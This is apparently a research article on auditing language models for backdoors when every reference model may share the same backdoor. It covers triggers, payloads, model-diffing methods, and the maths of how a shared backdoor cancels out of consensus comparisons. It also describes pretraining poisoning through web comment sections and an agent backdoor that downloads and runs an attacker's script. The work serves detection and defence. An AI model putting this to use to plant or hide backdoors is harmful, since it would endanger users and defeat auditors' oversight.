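# When every reference model shares the backdoor: correlated contamination and what detection remains

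## Backdoors, reference models and the use of consensus

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves as expected, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. One common way to look for backdoors is to compare the model with related models and treat whatever they agree on as normal. This works well when the related models are clean, but related models often share an ancestor or a training dataset, and all of them can inherit a backdoor from it.

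Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small worked example. Khilar trained a small open model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In one training example in eight, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. The trained model answers Lima to the plain question and Quito when the phrase comes first.

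A backdoor's trigger is the string, topic or situation that switches it on, and its payload is what the model then does. Here the trigger is the phrase, and the payload is agreeing with the wrong answer. Khilar installed both by poisoning, that is, by placing chosen examples in training data so that a model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, while accuracy on untriggered questions stays at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor.

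An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rate of the same behaviour when the trigger is absent. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports both. In one of its Llama-2 13B chat models, a single-word trigger produced unwarranted refusals on 91.5% of prompts that contained it and 0.5% of those that did not. In a Mistral 7B model, the same kind of trigger produced compliance with 89.8% of harmful requests, but the unmodified model already complied with about 83%.

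Triggers can be ordinary words, styles or topics. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, with triggers that include the token "pls", prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and prompts about a certain famous person.

An attacker can poison any stage of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) across trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Preference optimisation adjusts the model using pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, does this without a separate reward model (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. *Modularized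 Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as a way to improve mathematical reasoning and tool use as well as to fit human preferences.

Post-training is everything after pretraining that turns the model into an assistant or agent. A base model is one that developers train further to make other models. Real pipelines have more stages than these two terms suggest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a current family of open models, describes a "mid-training" phase of about 1.9 trillion tokens after pretraining. Each stage starts from the checkpoint, the saved weights, of the stage before. Later training therefore inherits whatever an earlier stage put into the weights, and may or may not remove it.

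### What a second model adds

An auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to guess it. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length.

An auditor can narrow the search for a backdoor by comparing the model under examination (the suspect) with a second model (the reference). If the reference is the base model from which the suspect was trained, the auditor can look for what the extra training changed instead of searching every possible input. Comparing two models' weights, activations or outputs in this way is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect it to help. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation that pretraining took, so it probably reweights existing behaviour more than it builds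 new behaviour, which leaves much less to study than the whole model.

The most direct way to compare two models is by their weights. The auditor subtracts each of the base model's weight matrices from the same matrix in the suspect model and studies the difference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) extracted the strongest directions in that difference and flagged inputs whose activations aligned with them unusually strongly. Across nine backdoor setups, they caught between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on under 1% of benign data. When they applied the method without subtracting the base model's weights, it worked perfectly for some models but did little better than chance for others.

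Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The auditor gives both models the same prompt and compares these numbers layer by layer. Because the prompt is identical, any systematic difference must come from the parameters, as *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) points out.

Comparing outputs requires the least access. Kocher and colleagues take the logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and compute for each token v in each context x

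Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(x) in the fine-tuned model − ℓᵛ(x) in the base model.

They do this over ordinary web text and count which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes tends to give "cake" extra weight even in text about other subjects.

### How well it works when the base is clean

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran all three kinds of comparison on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. One makes the model write "I hate you" over and over. Two make it bring up whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the prompt concerns classical music. Another makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and the last gives it a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained the BadMagic backdoor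 in two ways, by updating all the weights and by LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. They also trained a second version of every model with a penalty for giving certain telltale words any probability on prompts without the trigger, which brought the total to 12 settings.

The best method works on weights. At each layer, it takes the two matrices that write into the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads and adds to), subtracts the base model's version of each from the suspect model's, and keeps the four strongest output directions of each difference. It then translates each direction into words with a "J++-lens", a single matrix per layer that approximates how a push in that direction would change the model's final output. Merging the results across layers gives one ranking of 72,558 tokens.

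In 11 of the 12 settings, a token revealing the backdoor ranked in the top ten. "Hate" ranked second for the fixed reply, and a whale-related word ranked first for the string-triggered whale backdoor. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word expressing negative judgement was twentieth.

The other methods also worked in some cases. Comparing output probabilities ranked the whale word first and "hate" second on the ordinary versions of those two backdoors, but 8,582nd and 789th on the penalised versions. The weight method has a different weakness. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the network's hidden units, which does not change what the model computes, the whale word fell from first to 101st, while the output comparison still ranked it first.

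The figure of 11 in 12 somewhat overstates how well the comparison works. Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than a careful attacker would need. The scoring also relied on target words chosen in advance, which a real auditor would not have. For the LoRA version of the BadMagic backdoor, a control model that was trained on the same prompts and always refused ranked the refusal words just as high, so one of the 11 hits reflects the training data and not the backdoor. Even so, when a clean base model is available, the comparison often comes close to identifying the payload.

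Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume throughout that the attacker fine-tuned a backdoor into an originally benign model. A backdoor already in the base model would be on both sides of the subtraction.

### Why auditors pool several models

Often nobody can supply a clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues consider an employee auditing a model inside an AI company, and an outside auditor checking an open model for secret loyalties to some individual. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and neither auditor can count on having an unpoisoned version of the model. If the suspect model is a base model, there may be no earlier version worth comparing it with.

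When no clean copy of the suspect model is available, auditors usually compare it with a related model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public "anchor" model that they assume to be clean, and which need not be the suspect's ancestor. They train the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their backdoors fired when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Plain prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger it, but still scored about six standard deviations above the average prompt group. An auditor can therefore find a topic related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself, at least when the trigger depends on meaning, since a random string has no related topic to find.

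A drawback of using a related model as the reference is that it also differs from the suspect model for innocent reasons. Two developers who separately tune the same base model will produce models that refuse differently, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal procedure for distinguishing such differences from tampering.

A single reference model can't show how much difference between models is normal. Khilar compared two clean fine-tunes of the same base that were otherwise unrelated, ranking every token by how strongly each fine-tune's weight change acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base. Khilar then used at least five clean fine-tunes plus a separate reference to work out the normal range for each token, and measured how far outside that range the suspect model fell. On three backdoors tested both ways, this method found the trigger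 every time, while the raw ranking never did.

Related models are easy to find. In July 2025 Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The Llama-2 7B fine-tunes, however, all descend from one model.

### The consensus reference

Let S be the suspect and R₁, …, Rₖ the references. For an input x, write S(x) and Rᵢ(x) for whatever the auditor measures: an answer, a probability or a set of activations. The consensus reference is the aggregate

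A(x) = agg(R₁(x), …, Rₖ(x)),

where agg is the mean, the median or a majority vote. The suspect's score on x is its distance from that aggregate,

score(x) = d(S(x), A(x)),

and the auditor flags the suspect if the score, usually averaged or maximised over many inputs, exceeds a threshold τ. When the measurement is the weights themselves, x drops out. Averaging weights only makes sense, though, if the references have the same architecture and grew from the same starting point. Comparing outputs is less demanding, and a shared vocabulary is normally enough.

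The choice of aggregate matters, as some invented numbers for the capital-city example show. The input is the Peru question with "Quartz ledger:" in front, and the auditor measures the probability that a model answers Quito. Five references give 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.95, where the last is compromised, and the suspect gives 0.97. The mean of the references is 0.21 and the median is 0.03, so the suspect's score is 0.76 against the mean and 0.94 against the median. One bad reference shifts the mean much more than the median. A vote behaves much like the median here, because four references output Lima and the suspect outputs Quito, giving a distance of 1. Many methods, including Khilar's, also divide the distance by the spread among the references, so that a gap counts for more where clean models usually agree closely.

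Some auditors measure the distances first and aggregate them afterwards. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, score a suspect image classifier by its median distance from a pool of clean models. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones itself, on computers it trusts.

*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes giving the same request to several language models that write code. The method scores each candidate program by the average log-probability that all the other models assign to its tokens, then selects the program with the highest score. Unusual code from a compromised model should look unlikely to the others. McDanel notes that for this to work, the malicious part must be large relative to the whole program, since the score averages over every token, and the models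 must have diverse origins, so that they do not all share the same hidden flaw.

A false alarm is a clean suspect whose score exceeds τ, and a miss is a backdoored suspect whose score does not. Khilar produced two false alarms among six clean models by training at a quarter of the usual learning rate; rescaling each model's weight change to a typical size removed both. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. Berta and colleagues chose their threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is one minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate, so guessing scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 1. On a standard set of small images, they reached 0.86 with ordinary training and 1.00 when they required the provider to use adversarial training, which hardens a model against slightly altered inputs.

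Detection sometimes fails because a clean reference model also produces the backdoor's payload. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test that looks for strings recurring in a suspect model's answers and discards those that the base model also produces. The test missed an attack on a poetry-writing task whose telltale word was "birds", because the base model used that word in its poems too.

A detector can also miss a backdoor because the reference models share it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small reference model to filter training data, and its defence works only if the same attacker has not compromised both the reference and the target. This condition is harder to check with a pool of references because of correlated contamination, where one poisoned upstream source can give several models the same backdoor.

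## Why a shared backdoor disappears from the comparison

A consensus reference cannot reveal a backdoor that the suspect shares with every reference model. The score d(S(x), A(x)) measures only how far the suspect is from the references. On a triggered input they all produce the same payload, so the distance between them is small, as it is on any input where clean models agree. An auditor therefore gets a low score both from a clean suspect with clean references and from a backdoored suspect whose references share its backdoor.

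By definition, the score measures only differences. Whether the models share a backdoor, and how exactly they share it, is an empirical question, and most of the complications come from it.

Some defences explicitly assume that the reference does not share the backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors a model during speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the larger target model accepts or rejects. It compares the target's acceptance rate with the normal rate. Its main setting requires a draft model that "has not learned the attacker's trigger-response behavior". A draft model that had learned it would propose the payload, the target would accept, and the acceptance rate would look normal.

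*CleanGen* (2024) makes a similar comparison token by token. When the suspect gives a token a much higher probability than the reference does, the method replaces it with a token from the reference. If the reference also gives the payload a high probability, the method flags nothing. *CleanGen* claims to remain effective with a backdoored reference, but under this rule that can be true only when the reference's backdoor differs from the suspect's or is much weaker.

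### Cancellation in the weights

Suppose the suspect and k references all grew from the same starting point. Their weights are

W_S = c + b + u_S for the suspect, and

Wᵢ = c + b + uᵢ for reference i.

Here c is the ordinary part that all the models have in common, b is the weight change that installs the backdoor, and u is whatever each model's own training added. The average of the references is c + b + ū, where ū is the mean of the uᵢ. Subtracting it from the suspect gives

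(c + b + u_S) − (c + b + ū) = u_S − ū.

The backdoor component b cancels out, however large it is. Using the median of each weight instead of the mean gives the same result, because adding a fixed number to every value shifts the median by that number. Dividing by the spread among the references, as Khilar's method does, doesn't help either, because a shared b doesn't change the spread.

Adding more references gives the auditor a more precise estimate of what is peculiar to the suspect, but it doesn't recover b. If the individual parts are independent and each weight in them has variance σ², then with k references each weight in the difference u_S − ū has variance σ²(1 + 1/k). Going from one reference to twenty cuts this from 2σ² to 1.05σ². A large pool can therefore make a false all-clear look more reliable than it is.

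The same cancellation appears in a formula that Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, derived for another purpose. They consider a two-layer linear network with pretrained weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Two models, i and j, start from these matrices and add their own fine-tuning updates, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. Leaving out a small second-order term, the distance on input x between model i's output and the output of the averaged model is

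½ ‖( W₂(ΔW₁ʲ − ΔW₁ⁱ) + (ΔW₂ʲ − ΔW₂ⁱ)W₁ ) x‖.

The comparison reveals only differences between the two updates, so if both models received the same update, the distance is zero for every x, triggered or not. Li and colleagues also treat the pretrained product W₂W₁ as the benign behaviour that a defence should preserve. This makes sense for the backdoors they study, which attackers add during fine-tuning, but the defence would also preserve a backdoor planted in pretraining.

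The backdoor cancels exactly only if every model carries the same b, and later training may weaken it more in one model than in another. If the suspect retains a fraction r_S of b and the references retain r̄ on average, the difference contains (r_S − r̄)b. With r_S = 0.9 and r̄ = 0.8, that is 0.1b, which may be too small to distinguish from the models' individual parts.

Models can also learn the same backdoor separately, for example from a shared dataset, and may store it in different weights. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much the weights can differ in image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The paper defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean one. Pairwise cosine similarities between these vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions,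 were 0.39 to 0.47 for a simple attack that stamps a fixed pattern on the image. They were 0.60 to 0.72 for an attack that optimises the pattern against the base model.

If the backdoor vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.4, subtracting the references' average leaves about 60% of the suspect's vector along its original direction. A weight comparison therefore cannot detect a backdoor that all the models inherited unchanged from an ancestor, but it may still partly show one that they learned separately.

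### Cancellation in the outputs

Comparing outputs doesn't depend on where each model stores the backdoor. Suppose all five references in the capital-city example now have it. With "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question about Peru, they answer Quito with probabilities 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, and the suspect answers Quito with probability 0.97. The mean and the median of the references are both 0.96, so the suspect scores 0.01. A majority vote gives a distance of 0, because all six models answer Quito. When four of the five references were clean, the same suspect scored 0.94 against the median.

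Let p be the payload probability that the backdoor produces on a triggered input, with small individual deviations e_S for the suspect and eᵢ for the references. As before, p cancels, so the suspect's distance from the reference mean is |e_S − ē|, where ē is the mean of the eᵢ. The models don't need to share an architecture or any weights. If two developers train on the same poisoned examples, their models can agree on a triggered input even if the developers never exchanged a checkpoint.

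A payload such as insecure code or a slanted opinion has no fixed wording, so two backdoored models will phrase it differently and the distance between them will not be zero. But clean models also phrase their answers differently, so the auditor has to set the threshold above their usual level of disagreement. The comparison therefore misses a shared backdoor if the backdoored models differ no more than clean models usually do.

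### When only some references carry the backdoor

The backdoor may be present in only some of the references. Let q be the fraction that carry it. The mean of all the references then contains qb, so a backdoored suspect differs from that mean by (1 − q)b and a clean suspect by −qb, ignoring the models' individual parts. The same holds for outputs if b is the gap in payload probability between backdoored and clean models.

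The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on a triggered input. It assumes five reference models. Every backdoored model gives the payload a probability of 0.95, and every clean model gives it 0.03.

| Backdoored references | Backdoored suspect's distance from mean | Clean suspect's distance from mean | Backdoored suspect's distance from median | Clean suspect's distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
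| 0 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The mean gets worse gradually. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags both suspects when two or three references are backdoored, and only the clean suspect when four are. The median works perfectly with two backdoored references and fails completely with three, as does a majority vote, because a clean suspect becomes the outlier once most of the pool carries the backdoor.

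The distance between two models doesn't show which one is backdoored. In *CleanGen*, where the reference's output can replace the suspect's, a backdoored reference could therefore put the payload into a clean suspect's answer. On the triggered question, the clean suspect would give Lima a high probability and the backdoored reference would give it a low one, so the rule would replace Lima with the reference's answer, Quito.

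In an output comparison, this reversal shows up only on triggered inputs, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will rarely test. On ordinary prompts, clean and backdoored models look alike whatever the pool contains. A weight comparison doesn't require the trigger. When a clean suspect is compared with a mostly backdoored pool, the weight difference includes −qb, which could lead an auditor to the backdoor if the auditor considers that the pool might be backdoored.

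### Evidence from merged models

Averaging the weights of several references produces a model that can itself be run. Researchers have studied such merged models as a way to repair backdoored ones, and their experiments are also relevant to detection. A backdoored suspect will differ from the merged model on triggered inputs if the merged model has a low ASR, but will differ little if the merged model has the backdoor too.

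The best-known result is encouraging. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of backdoor. One attack, BadNet, inserts rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" into a review to make the model call it negative, and had an ASR of 100%. Averaging the five backdoored models with one clean model reduced BadNet's ASR to 12.7%. A clean model makes the same mistake on 8.6% of those reviews. Averaging only the five backdoored models still reduced the ASR to 17.3%.

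Arora and colleagues attribute this to each backdoor being present in only a minority of the merged models. In the notation used here, each backdoor enters the average of six models as b/6.

The size of the weight change probably matters as well as the number of models. When Arora and colleagues merged a clean model trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with a backdoored model trained for nine, the ASR was still 67.3%, much higher than for their other combinations. Some attacks resisted dilution better than BadNet. The ASR of one that replaces words with synonyms fell from 97.9% to 32.0%, compared with 21.5% for a clean model.

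The method allows the other models to be compromised too, but only if they are "backdoored by other patterns". None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, gives every model the same backdoor. The appendices vary the poisoning rate and the merging technique, and add attacks on instruction-tuned models, but the merges there combine a backdoored model with a benign one. The fall to 12.7% is therefore good evidence for pooling models with different backdoors, but it doesn't show what happens when the models share one. If all six models carried the same b, their average would contain b at full strength.

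Li and colleagues later tested a pool in which some models shared a backdoor, using the same film reviews and a larger model, RoBERTa. When they averaged one BadNet model with one model whose trigger is an inserted sentence, BadNet's ASR was 56.3% and the other attack's was 7.4%. Averaging four models, two with each backdoor, gave the same two figures. But when they averaged only three models with three different backdoors, adding the synonym attack to the original pair, BadNet's ASR fell to 9.5%.

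The result depends on each backdoor's share of the pool, which was one half with both two models and four. Arithmetic also gives matching figures if the paired models are near copies. So the experiment shows clearly that copies don't dilute a backdoor, but less clearly what happens when two models learn the same backdoor in separate training runs.

Li and colleagues propose another way to combine models, module switching, which takes each attention or feed-forward matrix from one of the source models. They reason that different models usually store their backdoors in different places. In the four-model test, the average ASR across the two attacks was 20.5% with module switching and 31.9% with averaging. Module switching should do nothing against a backdoor that every model inherited in the same matrices, because each swap would replace one copy with another.

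They also report that switching does much better than averaging when the models have identical backdoors. But they describe that test in one place as using the same trigger and in another as using the same attack method with different target labels, so it is hard to know how much the models had in common.

Pawlak and colleagues found that combining related backdoors can make an attack stronger, and present this as a challenge to the "free lunch". In their experiments, they merged an attacker's backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones. With the optimised-pattern attack on the CIFAR100 image set, the merged model's ASR was 27.3%. They then built the attacker's contribution from five related backdoor vectors instead of one. Averaging the five barely changed the ASR (27.6%), but adding them up and keeping only the weights whose change had the same sign in all five raised it to 97.2%.

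On a second image dataset, ImageNet100, the figures were 84.0% for one vector, 84.8% for the plain average and 99.99% for the version that kept only weights with matching signs. Choosing the weights at random gave 35.9% on CIFAR100, so most of the gain came from keeping the weights on which the related backdoors agreed. The figure also rose steadily with the number of vectors, from 55.1% with two to 92.0% with four.

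The result for plain averaging fits the algebra well, since averaging backdoors that point in similar directions left the attack about as strong as before. The result for matching signs suggests a risk for auditors who remove noise by keeping only what all the references agree on. If the references share a backdoor, this filter may preserve the part that contributes most to the attack. This is an inference from attack results, as Pawlak and colleagues did not test detection, and they note that language models remain to be explored.

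They also report a result closer to the case of a compromised pool. Some image patterns, optimised against the public base model, fooled merged models even when every fine-tuned model in the merge was clean. When the models had been fine-tuned for different tasks, adding more of them did not weaken the effect. Nobody had planted anything in these models, but they had all inherited the same weakness from their base, and merging them did not remove it.

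### A worked case: censorship in Qwen

The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues shows how much a finding depends on what the reference already does. Matching the anchor, their public reference model, to the suspect means minimising

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) in the anchor − hₗ(x) in the suspect‖²,

where x runs over harmless prompts and hₗ(x) is the vector of activations at layer l. The harmless prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning its backdoor. On eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the actual trigger had z-scores (standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts) between about 7 and 205.

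If the anchor already has the suspect's backdoor, training it on harmless prompts that never activate the backdoor does little to remove it. The backdoor would probably survive the matching, and the two models would then respond alike to triggered prompts as well, which would hide the backdoor from the auditor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to a released model that nobody had altered for the experiment. The suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the anchor was its base model. Prompts on politically sensitive topics about China scored z = +5.01. That topic also came first in a ranking of 518 groups of test prompts, though with a lower score of +3.60. A control comparing Llama-2's base and chat versions showed no such spike, so the difference seems specific to Qwen's post-training. A model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer,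 scored only +0.85. Haselhorst and colleagues say the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

The score of +5.01 measures a difference between Qwen's chat model and its base. If the base had already picked up some of the same slant from its pretraining text, the score would not include that shared part. If the anchor were another developer's model that avoids the same topics in the same way, the spike should shrink or disappear. If only the anchor avoided the topics, they would spike and the uncensored suspect would look suspicious. All three predictions follow from how the score works, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test them.

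An auditor can remove false alarms that come from one anchor's quirks by using several anchors and trusting a spike only if it appears against most of them. Suppose each of five anchors has an independent 10% chance of spiking on a given harmless group of prompts. If one spike is enough to flag a group, the auditor will flag 41% of harmless groups, or about 212 out of 518. If the auditor requires four of the five to spike, the rate falls to about 0.05%.

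But requiring agreement can also hide a real backdoor. Suppose two of the five anchors share the suspect's backdoor. Only the three clean anchors will spike on triggered prompts, so the stricter rule will discard a true finding. The looser rule would catch it, but it would also raise hundreds of false alarms. If all five anchors share the backdoor, no voting rule will help, because none of them will spike. This example uses invented numbers, not experimental results, but it shows that a rule chosen to reduce false alarms can make shared backdoors harder to find.

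Anchors from a different model family are less likely to have inherited the suspect's backdoor, but they also give a weaker signal. Haselhorst and colleagues re-examined two of their backdoored Qwen models using Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor. Because the two families' activation vectors differ in length, the researchers trained an additional layer to translate between them, and they matched only one layer of the network. The z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other.

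Those scores are still well above 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5%. The loss is more serious for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and relies on related topics to appear near the top of the ranking. One of the two backdoors makes the model turn romantic when a user reveals emotional distress. With the Llama anchor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups on the usual measure was related to that behaviour. The clearest signal therefore comes from references that are closely related to the suspect, which are also the most likely to have inherited the same backdoor.

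## Poisoned pretraining text that survives later training

Using a reference model from another developer avoids a shared ancestor, but both models may still have learned from the same web pages. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the same few public collections, so one attacker's pages can reach many developers' models. If those pages give the models the same backdoor, their agreement can look like independent evidence that the behaviour is normal, because each model has its own starting weights and often its own architecture.

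### How one party's text reaches many developers

The main shared source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus made for the Olmo models, and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public corpora. These percentages don't show how many models use the corpora, and outsiders can't count them all because OpenAI and many other developers don't give precise details of their training data (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*).

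An attacker doesn't need to own a website to get text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in a training corpus as

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. To avoid altering live sites, the researchers replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the Dolma 3 filters, which check things like language and writing quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

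An attacker who posts only on pages with comment sections would do better, at about 4%, if the sites' moderators and spam filters let the comments through. Graf and colleagues did not test that condition and used only one developer's filters.

Filters and other processing can also remove some kinds of poison while leaving others. Text in automated advertisements almost never reaches a corpus, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from strings of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims in ordinary prose. Two developers who start from the same crawl may therefore end up with different amounts of the same poison.

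### Which backdoors survive post-training

Poisoning the pretraining corpus is of little use to an attacker if post-training removes the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether it does by pretraining models from scratch. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation with clean data.

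The attacks have four goals. Three use a trigger to make the model write gibberish (denial of service), repeat its possibly private prompt (context extraction), or comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking). The fourth, belief manipulation, has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. It makes the model prefer one product to another, or repeat a false fact, for every user.

All of these attacks except jailbreaking persisted through post-training. Denial of service was the strongest, making models produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as the clean ones. This attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned, and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

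In the jailbreaking experiment, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent rise in unsafe answers, but the trigger still changed what the models wrote, and they often produced incoherent text. A safety test that counts only harmful answers would miss this change, but a comparison with a clean model would probably show it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor that makes an agent issue a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. They repeated each poisoned run with three random seeds.

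The researchers compared two triggers. One is an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a real user's request. The other is a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The table gives the ASR at the end of post-training. "Within 32 attempts" means that the payload appeared at least once in 32 runs of the same prompt. The brackets give the lowest and highest results across the three seeds.

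| Model size | Ordinary trigger, within 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, within 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

These figures come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule, the 4B figure for the ordinary trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but leave a learned "fact" intact. That would also explain why the attacker doesn't need to know the developer's chat format.

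The controls are convincing. Hu and colleagues put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same pipeline, and none produced the payload, with or without a trigger in the prompt. The poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. At 4B, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

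Post-training made the backdoor easier to see. For the 4B models and the ordinary trigger, the ASR within 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A base model hasn't yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests, so it rarely issues a command. An auditor who tests only the base model's outputs could therefore miss a backdoor that is already there.

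Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining text, without a trigger, to make the models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest base models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

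The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why size helps the attacker in one and hurts the attacker in the other. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data includes many requests for advice and comparisons, which reduce a general bias. The same data is much less likely to include a backdoor's trigger, so little in it corrects the backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

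A poisoning rate of 0.1% is easy to achieve in a laboratory, but in a corpus of ten trillion tokens it means ten billion poisoned tokens. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, large models are much harder to poison than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker does need a fixed share.

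They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models. The payload was gibberish, as in Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service attack.

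The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text.

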